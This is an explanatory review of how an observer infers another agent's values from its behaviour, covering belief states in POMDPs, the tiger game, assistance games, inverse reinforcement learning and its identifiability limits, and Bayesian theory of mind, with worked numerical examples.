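# Inferring other agents' values from behaviour with history-dependent belief states

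## The problem and the idea of a belief state

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what another agent wants from what it does. The problem arises whenever one agent must act for or alongside another without direct access to the other's wishes. In much of the research on this problem, which spans robotics, game theory, cognitive science and artificial intelligence, the agent doing the inferring, called the observer, keeps a probability distribution over what the other agent might want and updates it after each of the other's actions. This distribution is a belief state, and it depends on the observer's history, which is its sequence of actions and observations so far.

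*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) describes an assistant trained to help people build houses in a block world modelled on the game Minecraft. The person knows the plan of the house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The assistant needs to know very little about the plan to dig out a foundation the person has outlined, but a great deal to add the final decorations. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke a single block, and the assistant then removed the other surplus blocks. Houses are regular, so a wall that is too high in one place is probably too high along its whole length, and the assistant could infer from one broken block that the others should go too. In a study with human players, participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average,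 compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human in the same role.

In this work, an agent's "values" are its reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. Modellers usually fix the form of the rule and leave one quantity in it unknown, the reward parameter $\theta$. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who wants office supplies and values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, with $\theta$ somewhere between 0 and 1. Learning the person's values means learning $\theta$, not adopting the values. In another example from the paper, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself.

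A single action rarely settles what a person values. Suppose the person in the office example can make two items in all and chooses what is best by the formula. If they make two paperclips, $\theta$ is at least 0.5, but it could be 0.51 or 0.99, since both values lead to the same choice. Sometimes an action carries no information about the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who stack blocks into one of two shapes, where only the person knows which. Both shapes start from one block on the ground, and the person does not care where it goes. The first block therefore fits both goals equally well, and seeing it placed leaves the robot as uncertain as before.

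### Acting on a state that cannot be seen

The standard model for such decisions was first used to represent uncertainty about the physical world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The *state* is everything about the world that matters to the task, in this case the robot's location. An *action* is something the agent can do, and it may not go as intended, as when the robot overshoots a turn. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors detect after the action, and it can be misleading because one junction may look like another. The *reward* is a number that depends on the state and the action taken in it. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, often with a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. A *policy*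 is a complete rule for choosing actions.

Together with the probabilities that connect them, these parts make up a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of one agent acting on a state it observes only imperfectly. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the world's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action, regardless of how the world reached the present state.

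If a policy's only input is the latest observation, the robot does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it will fail in most office buildings. The policy could instead take the whole history of actions and observations, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With three possible actions and two possible observations, there are six combinations at every step, and so more than 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

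The belief state is the way out. Let $b(s)$ be the probability the agent currently gives to state $s$. The agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Its new probability for each state $s'$ is then

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action moves the world from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of the observation if the world is now in $s'$. This is Bayes' rule with a prediction placed in front of it. The sum carries the old belief forward through the action. The factor $O$ then favours the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

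Kaelbling and colleagues trace the update along a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to the three ordinary cells. It moves east and does not reach the goal, so its probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again without reaching the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although it has seen only identical cells, the agent is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4, because moving east from cell 2 would probably have taken it to the goal.

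Once the agent has computed this distribution, it can discard the history without losing anything relevant to future decisions. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Under the Markov assumption, what happens in the future depends only on the present state and the agent's actions from now on. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore give the same probabilities for all future observations and rewards under any plan, so a plan that is best after one is also best after the other. This holds only if the agent computes its belief from the right probabilities. If $T$ or $O$ is wrong, the update still produces a probability distribution, but an incorrect one.

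A shorter summary, such as the single most probable state, would not be enough, because the best action can also depend on how certain the agent is. An agent that is 51% sure that it is in a particular place has the same best guess as one that is 99% sure, but the first may benefit from stopping to read a sign.

### The tiger game

The usual small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door brings a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side with probability 0.15. Listening does not move the tiger. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random.

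At first the agent gives each side a probability of 0.5. If it hears a growl on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

and a second growl on the left raises this to $0.7225/(0.7225+0.0225)$, or about 0.97. A growl on the right would instead have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. The order of the growls never matters. Left, right, left gives the same belief as a single left, and calls for the same action.

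Suppose the agent has one step remaining and believes with probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$ on average, and listening is worth $-1$. The two are equal at $p = 0.9$, so opening the right-hand door is better than listening only when $p$ is above $0.9$.

| Growls heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
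|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| One left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| One left, one right | 0.50 | −45 |

After one growl, the tiger is much more likely to be on the left, but an agent that acted on that guess right away would lose on average.

On the last step, listening only lets the agent avoid opening a door, for a small penalty. With more steps ahead, it also provides useful information. Over an unlimited run with later rewards discounted, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises from two growls to five. A lead of four would already bring the belief to about 0.92, above the one-step threshold, but when the game continues, listening for another growl is still worth the penalty. In both versions the agent needs to remember only the lead,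 which determines the belief state exactly.

### Putting another agent's values into the hidden state

A POMDP models only one decision-maker, so the transition probabilities have to account for anyone else in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, show the drawback of this in the tiger game. Suppose that someone unseen may open a door between growls, with a probability of 0.1 for each door, and that the tiger moves at random if they do. Two growls on the left then support a belief of only about 0.95 that the tiger is there, since it may have moved after the first. The agent also cannot learn about the intruder, because the model treats the intruder as a fixed rate of noise however long the two interact.

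The alternative is to make the unknown fact about the other agent part of the state. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, do this for an assistant whose user has a hidden goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to reach. Each state is a pair. One half is the visible situation, and the other half is the goal, which the assistant never sees and which stays the same throughout an episode. The user's actions take the place of the growls. If $b(\theta)$ is the observer's belief about the reward parameter, and the other agent does $a$ in situation $s$, then

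$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The prediction step has dropped out, because a fixed $\theta$ has nowhere to move.

Suppose a person is steering a robot arm towards one of two pieces of food, and people push the joystick towards the piece they want 85% of the time. One push to the left raises the observer's probability that the person wants the left piece from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97, as with the tiger. The formula also covers the first block in the stacking task. The probability of that block is the same under both goals, so multiplying by it leaves the observer's belief unchanged.

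The arithmetic is the same in both examples, but the 0.85 is harder to check in the food example. In the tiger game it describes the agent's hearing, which someone could measure by putting a tiger behind a known door. In the food example it is an assumption about how people with a given desire behave, and nobody can see the desire to check it. The accuracy of the inference depends on $P(a \mid s, \theta)$, the observer's model of how desires lead to actions. If two values of $\theta$ lead to the same behaviour in every situation the observer meets, the observer cannot distinguish them, however long the history.

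Keeping the whole distribution also lets a robot help before it knows the user's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested a feeding arm of this kind. An earlier method began to help only once it could confidently predict which bite the user had chosen. It assisted 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold. Javdani and colleagues instead treated the goal as hidden state and chose movements that were good on average over the current belief. While the user's choice was still unclear, their arm turned the fork the right way and moved towards all the bites. Users finished sooner, with less joystick input, and preferred this arm for feeding, though they showed no clear preference in a simpler grasping task. As a shortcut, however, the planner computed its plans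 as if the goal were about to become known, so it never acted merely to gain information, unlike the agent in the tiger game, which listens.

Shortcuts of this kind are common because planning with a hidden goal is hard even where updating the belief is easy. Fern and colleagues proved that, even when every action has a predictable effect, the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof relies on contrived cases in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and most real users' actions reveal more than that.

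The hidden part of the state can contain more than one number, and it can change over time. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) models human-robot collaboration with an objective that stays fixed within an episode, but the robot also tracks what the person is capable of and what the person thinks the robot can do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference change between rounds, so an action in one round may be no guide to what the person wants in the next. Laidlaw and colleagues found that they could predict their builders' actions better from the history than from the current scene and the goal alone. For people whose actions depend on history in this way, a belief about $\theta$ is no longer a sufficient statistic, and the hidden state must also include whatever the person retains from earlier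 steps.

What the observer's belief state must include depends heavily on how the other agent regards the observer. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually assumes that the agent ignores the observer and gets on with its task. If the two agents are modelling each other, the state hidden from each includes the other's belief state. Interactive POMDPs are built for this case. An agent may also want the observer to understand it, and choose its actions partly for what they will reveal. The human can do this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows.

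## Inferring a reward function from one agent's actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. The environment is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see.

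Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally and worked out the set of all reward functions that would make its behaviour optimal. The set is large and always includes the function that gives zero everywhere, because under that function no behaviour is better than any other. To pick one member, they added a rule of thumb: prefer a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. The behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer that function to the rest of the set.

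Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to the whole set of possible reward functions. They give the example of an agent that always returns to one particular state. Its next move from there leaves it in place with probability 0.4 and takes it to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may value one of the other two and return in order to reach it. A single best guess would hide this ambiguity. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method, when given the agent's complete policy, amounts to picking the most probable reward function under an implicit prior that most states have a reward near zero.

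### The likelihood of an action

To update its belief, the observer needs a formula for $P(a \mid s, \theta)$, its model of how desires lead to actions. Some assumption is unavoidable here. As Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, point out, behaviour alone supports no useful conclusion if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent plans. Bayesian IRL commonly uses

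$$P(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the total reward, by the standard of $\theta$, that the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches an agent that never makes a mistake. Costly mistakes are always less likely than cheap ones.

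Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the agent tries to earn reward rather than experimenting to learn about its surroundings, and that its policy doesn't change with time or experience. Given $\theta$, each choice is then independent of the earlier ones, and the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The observer can therefore multiply in each action's probability as it occurs and keep only the result, so the posterior over rewards is a belief state. The second assumption fails if the person is still learning where things are in a new kitchen, because their early choices come from a different policy than their later ones. The product then gives the wrong probability for the history.

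Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. The observer starts by assigning equal probability to two hypotheses, that A is worth 1 to the person and B is worth 0, or the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the option they prefer with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. With $\beta = 3$, that probability is 0.95. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that the person prefers A by $e^\beta$, and each choice of B divides them by the same factor.

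| Choices so far | Belief in "prefers A", $\beta = 1$ | Belief in "prefers A", $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| A, A | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| A, A, A | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.88 | 0.998 |

After seeing the person choose A three times and B once, one observer assigns a 12% probability to the person preferring B and the other assigns 0.2%. The two observers differ only because of $\beta$.

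The history carries some information about $\beta$. A person with $\beta = 3$ picks the better option 95% of the time, so they would seldom slip once in four choices. Averaged over the two hypotheses, this sequence has probability 0.060 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.021 at $\beta = 3$. An observer that starts with equal belief in both values of $\beta$ would end with a probability of 0.91 that the person prefers A. This inference about $\beta$ is possible only because the example fixes the preferred option's worth at 1. A person with $\beta = 3$ and a difference of 1 between the options behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 3, so choices alone cannot separate how much someone cares from how carefully they choose.

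In larger problems the reward function may have a separate unknown number for every state, and the observer cannot list all the possibilities. Ramachandran and Amir instead drew samples from the posterior, using a random walk that spends more time at more probable reward functions. They tested this on randomly generated MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with competent but imperfect simulated agents. One agent had stopped learning before it found the best policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They could check this because they had set the agents' rewards themselves, which is impossible with a person.

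They also proved that an observer that must commit to a policy based on its present belief does best, on average, by planning for the mean of the reward functions it considers possible. This makes acting on the belief much simpler. The result does not apply to an observer that can learn more later, because it may do better to wait or look for evidence.

### Whole routes instead of single actions

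When some choices lead to further choices, applying the Boltzmann formula at each one can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a driver with three equally good routes from one place to another, two of which share their first stretch of road. At the first junction the driver has two equally good options, so the formula gives each a probability of 50%. The two routes that share a road therefore get 25% each, while the third gets 50%.

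Ziebart and colleagues assigned each whole route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Among all the distributions that match the average features of the observed routes, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, this one has the maximum entropy, so it adds no preference beyond what the features imply. The three equally rewarding routes now each have a probability of one third. If a driver takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the driver is indifferent according to the action-by-action model, but under the maximum-entropy model the first route's reward is about 0.69 higher than that of either alternative.

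The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The researchers fitted the drivers' shared road preferences on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given the start and destination. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The gain over the action-by-action model is small, though statistically significant, and a model that predicts routes well can still be wrong about why drivers choose them.

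The original method chose the single set of reward weights that best fitted the data. An observer can instead use the same route probabilities as a likelihood and keep a distribution over the weights. The observer can update this distribution after each turn, because the model also implies a probability for every action at every junction. The 2008 paper used an approximation for environments where actions have random results. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, builds the randomness into the agent's planning. Gleave and Toyer described it as the most popular formulation of IRL in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

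### What behaviour cannot settle

None of these methods removes the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, and more data of the same sort does not remove it either. Besides the all-zero function, the simplest case is a constant. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision, because every course of action gains equally. (If the agent can end the task, a constant does matter, since a bonus for every step is a reason to carry on.)

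A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Then replace the reward $R$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

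Suppose someone walks from home across a bridge to a shop. Reaching the shop is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The walk takes two steps, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at the start. Now let $\Phi$ be 5 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the bridge earns 4.5 and going on to the shop earns 5, so the total is $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5$, again 9. Turning back from the bridge earns $-5$, so walking to the bridge and back is worth 0 under both reward functions. The discounted loss from leaving the bridge cancels the gain from reaching it. An observer who sees only the person's walks therefore cannot tell whether they like being on the bridge.

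Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of different kinds. A perfectly rational agent's policy narrows the reward function only to the set that makes the same actions optimal. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a known $\beta$ reveals more, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much worse the alternatives are. In the example with two options, a perfectly rational person who prefers A always takes it, so the observer never learns how much they prefer it. If someone with $\beta = 1$ takes A 73% of the time, the observer can infer that the difference in reward is 1. This inference depends on the person's errors following the Boltzmann formula.

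Even then, potential shaping remains, as does a second ambiguity about chance outcomes. Suppose someone goes to a café where a friend turns up half the time. The visit may be worth 4 with the friend there and 0 without, or 2 regardless. The average is 2 in both cases, so the person's choices are the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. With the starting conditions and dynamics fixed, behaviour identifies these rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent never meets.

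If the observer only needs to act well in the environment where it watched the person, any reward function with the same best actions will do. But the choice of function matters when circumstances change. If the friend starts coming nine days in ten, the visit is worth 3.6 under one function and still 2 under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when the reward may depend on how an action turns out, an observer can learn a function that fits all the behaviour but leaves the value of actions whose consequences have changed essentially unconstrained.

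All these results assume that the observer's model of choice is correct. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) cites several studies in which the Boltzmann formula predicted human actions well. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. Skalse and Abate argue that an observer who wants to learn a person's true preferences, and not just imitate their behaviour, has to know how far errors in the model of choice distort the result.

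### Narrowing the set

One way to reduce the ambiguity in the café example is to watch the same person under different conditions. If they visit more often once the friend comes more often, the friend was part of the attraction. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied how to choose such conditions. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Each piece of feedback rules out some combinations of weights, and they measure ambiguity by the volume of those that remain. Unlimited feedback in one environment can still leave a large volume, but feedback from an environment with different dynamics can reduce it. Their algorithm picks environments that rule out different combinations and then picks the feedback to collect in each. With the same amount of feedback, it led to better decisions in new environments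 than spreading the feedback evenly.

They also compared types of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, since a demonstrated action is evidence against every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two courses of action narrowed them more, because they can rank courses that no sensible agent would take.

Changing the environment does not remove every ambiguity. In the bridge example, the gain on arrival cancels the loss on leaving along any path, so rearranging the roads will not reveal them. For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless to an observer planning on the person's behalf, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues (2021) in which using several environments did reduce the ambiguity, but there the reward could depend only on the state and the action,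 not on where the action led. Under that restriction, the cancellation works only for particular dynamics, so changing the dynamics can break it.

The algorithm of Larian and colleagues is designed for a teacher, who already knows the reward function and wants to convey it. An observer that does not know the reward function has to choose experiments based on its own belief state. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe a method in which the observer requests demonstrations in the states where it is least certain what the person would do. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer chooses where each new demonstration starts, either to reduce uncertainty about the reward as much as possible or to improve its own performance most. These aims can differ because some uncertainty about what a person values does not affect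 any decision the observer will face.

### Values that people never act on

People care about many things that they never get a chance to show, however well an observer chooses its experiments. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have had to run from one. The same goes for new technologies and for catastrophes that have never happened. Statistics about other people can help in some areas, such as recommending music, but there are no data for an unprecedented event.

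De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer values from other values. Much of what people want, they want because it leads to something else. The value of an outcome $o$ is then

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself. Each impact term is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$, according to the person's own beliefs about cause and effect. Someone who has never met a scorpion still values their health, and a scorpion threatens it.

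In de Font-Reaulx's main example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine's impact is $-4 - (-10) = 6$. If a sore arm is worth −3 to her, being vaccinated is worth 3 overall. An observer who knows how she feels about flu can predict that she will want the vaccine without having seen her choose one.

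The inference is much weaker in the other direction. De Font-Reaulx suggests that an observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. But her choice fits equally well if she does not mind flu at all and values being vaccinated in itself at 3, perhaps because she likes to follow medical advice. The total value is the same on both accounts, so even the frequency of her mistakes would not distinguish them. A weaker vaccine would distinguish them, because if it cut her risk only from 10% to 9%, its value would fall to −2 on the first account and stay at 3 on the second. Inferring values from other values is therefore ambiguous in the same way as inferring them from actions, and variation in circumstances helps with both.

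De Font-Reaulx also argues that IRL confuses reward with value, so that an IRL system watching Miriam might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. This warning is fair for a model that contains only the choice to be vaccinated, but less so for IRL in general. In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of an action depends on $Q_\theta$, which already includes the later consequences. If the model includes flu and the vaccine's effect on it, the observer can consider whether Miriam dislikes flu and use that hypothesis to predict what she would do about masks or crowded trains.

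The larger difficulty is that if any outcome may be valued for its own sake, $r(o)$ can account for whatever value the impact terms fail to explain, and the formula rules nothing out. It yields predictions only if the observer assumes that people value few things for their own sake, or already knows roughly what those things are. This is an assumption about values, much like the one implicit in Ng and Russell's method. De Font-Reaulx offers a conceptual argument but no experiment, so how far the assumption holds for real people remains open.

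The proposal is most convincing when the assumption hardly matters. A scorpion in the bedroom or a global catastrophe would damage almost anything a person might care about, so nearly every hypothesis in the observer's belief state implies the same answer. The proposal is much less useful for judging whether someone would give up a faster road to save a wetland, because the answer depends on the values the observer is unsure of. The calculation also uses the person's beliefs, which may be false. If Miriam thought the vaccine did nothing, she could refuse it no matter how much she dreaded the flu.

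## Inferring beliefs and values together

An observer who sees Miriam refuse a vaccine cannot tell whether she does not mind getting flu or thinks the vaccine does nothing. The same problem arises with any agent that cannot see everything relevant to its choice, because the agent acts on a belief state that depends on its history. The observer therefore has to infer that belief state along with the reward parameter.

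Suppose a person reaches for the left of two closed boxes, one holding snack X and the other snack Y. The snack they want is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0. If they are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, the probability that they reach for the box they think holds the snack they want is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. An observer starts with four equally likely hypotheses if they know neither which snack the person wants nor which box the person thinks it is in.

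| Snack the person wants | Snack they think is on the left | Probability of reaching left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| X | Y | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Y | X | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Y | Y | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The probability that the person wants X is $0.44 + 0.06 = 0.5$, the same as before they moved. But the observer is now 88% sure that the person thinks the snack they want is on the left. If it kept separate distributions for the person's desire and belief, both would be at 0.5 and this information would be lost. With the joint distribution, the observer can use it later. If the history shows that the person saw someone put X in the left box, only the two rows with X on the left remain, and the probability that the person wants X rises to $0.44/0.50 = 0.88$. If the observer is only 80% sure that the person thinks X is on the left, the probability is 0.73.

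The inference depends on what the person saw, which may differ from what is in the box. Suppose someone swaps the snacks while the person is out of the room. The person comes back and reaches left for X, but an observer that assumes they know about the swap wrongly becomes 88% sure that they want Y. After three such episodes, its confidence in this wrong answer rises to 99.8%.

The same method works for longer histories. Each hypothesis combines a reward parameter $\theta$ with an initial belief $b_0$. At every step, the observer does four things for each hypothesis:

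1. It simulates what the agent could see from where it was.
2. It updates the agent's supposed belief on that observation, as the agent itself would in a POMDP.
3. It computes how likely an agent with that belief and that $\theta$ would be to do what this one did.
4. It multiplies the weight of the hypothesis by that probability.

The result, once rescaled to sum to 1, is

$$P(\theta, b_0 \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\theta, b_0)\prod_t P(a_t \mid b_t, x_t, \theta)$$

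where $x_t$ is the agent's visible situation at step $t$ and $b_t$ is what $b_0$ has become by then. If the observer is unsure what the agent noticed, it averages over the possibilities. Its own belief state is now a distribution over another agent's belief states as well as over that agent's values.

### Bayesian theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to explain people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires "theory of mind". Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, compared people's judgements with those of an ideal observer that makes the calculation above. Participants watched animations of a student leaving an office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building.

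In one scenario, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that the student wants something else more and expects to find it behind the building. Turning back suggests that they prefer Korean food to Lebanese. The best explanation is that they like Mexican food most and wrongly thought the Mexican truck was there. The observer therefore infers both a false belief and a desire for a truck that never appears.

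In the model, each step has a utility of −1 for the student, and a meal at each truck has a utility between −20 and 100. Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had at first expected to find in the hidden spot. The model's estimates correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11 in a version where the student always knew where the trucks were, and to 0.61 and 0.39 in one where the student's beliefs never changed.

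*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported similar correlations from the same design. Its first experiment appears to reuse the 2011 participants, so it is not an independent replication. In a second experiment, 176 new participants judged where food carts were, instead of what a walker believed and wanted. They saw the walker's path but not the carts. They knew that the walker preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. For example, if the walker looks north, then west, then returns north to eat, cart B is probably in the north and cart A is probably in the west but closed. The table gives the correlations between participants' judgements and four models' predictions.

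| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last model used fitted weights to turn movement towards or away from a truck directly into ratings. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings are weak evidence that people reason as the full model does. The cart locations are better evidence, because the movement-based model did much worse than the full model there. The high correlation for desires also needs some care, because it comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, the model's predictions did not track people's ratings.

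Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model attributes beliefs and desires as people do, not that the attributions are true, and an animated student has no real desires to check them against. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even in areas where people do not, in which case an observer built to agree with human judges would share their mistakes.

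In this model, the observer reasons about the student but the student does not reason about the observer, which is the simplest case of an interactive POMDP. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended the approach to language in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). They explain how people interpret statements about what someone believes or knows by modelling how an observer infers that person's goals, beliefs and plans together from their actions.

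### Agents with a mistaken model of the world

Researchers call the general task an inverse POMDP. The observer uses an agent's behaviour to infer the POMDP the agent appears to be solving. This is easiest when the observer has a full record of what the agent observed and did, and knows the probabilities the agent uses to interpret its observations. The observer can then calculate the agent's belief state at each step, leaving only the reward to infer. The food-truck experiment has no such record, so the model reconstructs the student's observations from their line of sight.

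An agent may also be wrong about the probabilities themselves. Inverse rational control, an approach from neuroscience, assumes that an animal or person plans well using an internal model of the task, but that this model may be false. The observer estimates the model together with the reward. Suppose an agent in the tiger game, whose hearing is 85% accurate, waits for a lead of five growls when two would be enough. It may dread the tiger far more than a penalty of 100 implies, or it may dread the tiger no more than that but think its hearing is only 65% accurate. An observer that assumes the agent knows how well it hears will miss the second explanation.

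Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum give an everyday example of the same trade-off. Harold walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it closed. He may have thought it was probably open, or he may have needed a book so badly that a small chance was worth the walk. If the book is worth 20 to him and he gives the library a 50% chance of being open, the walk is worth 10 before counting the effort. It is also worth 10 if the book is worth 100 and he gives the library a 10% chance.

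Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) faced this ambiguity in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they estimated an expert's rewards and internal model together. An action can look attractive because its outcome is very valuable or because the expert is too optimistic about reaching it. They reduced the ambiguity with a prior that favours internal models under which the transitions in the data are likely. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how accurate they assume the expert to be. Their aim was good performance, and with this prior their algorithms outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot-control tasks. But the prior resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the expert is mostly right. If Harold is too optimistic about opening hours, a high $\lambda$ would lead the observer to overestimate how much he wants the book.

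A mistaken model can also leave out something that is there. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, use "construal" for the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she treats all buildings as obstacles, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut concludes she prefers the restaurant. Inverse construal estimates her reward function and her construal together.

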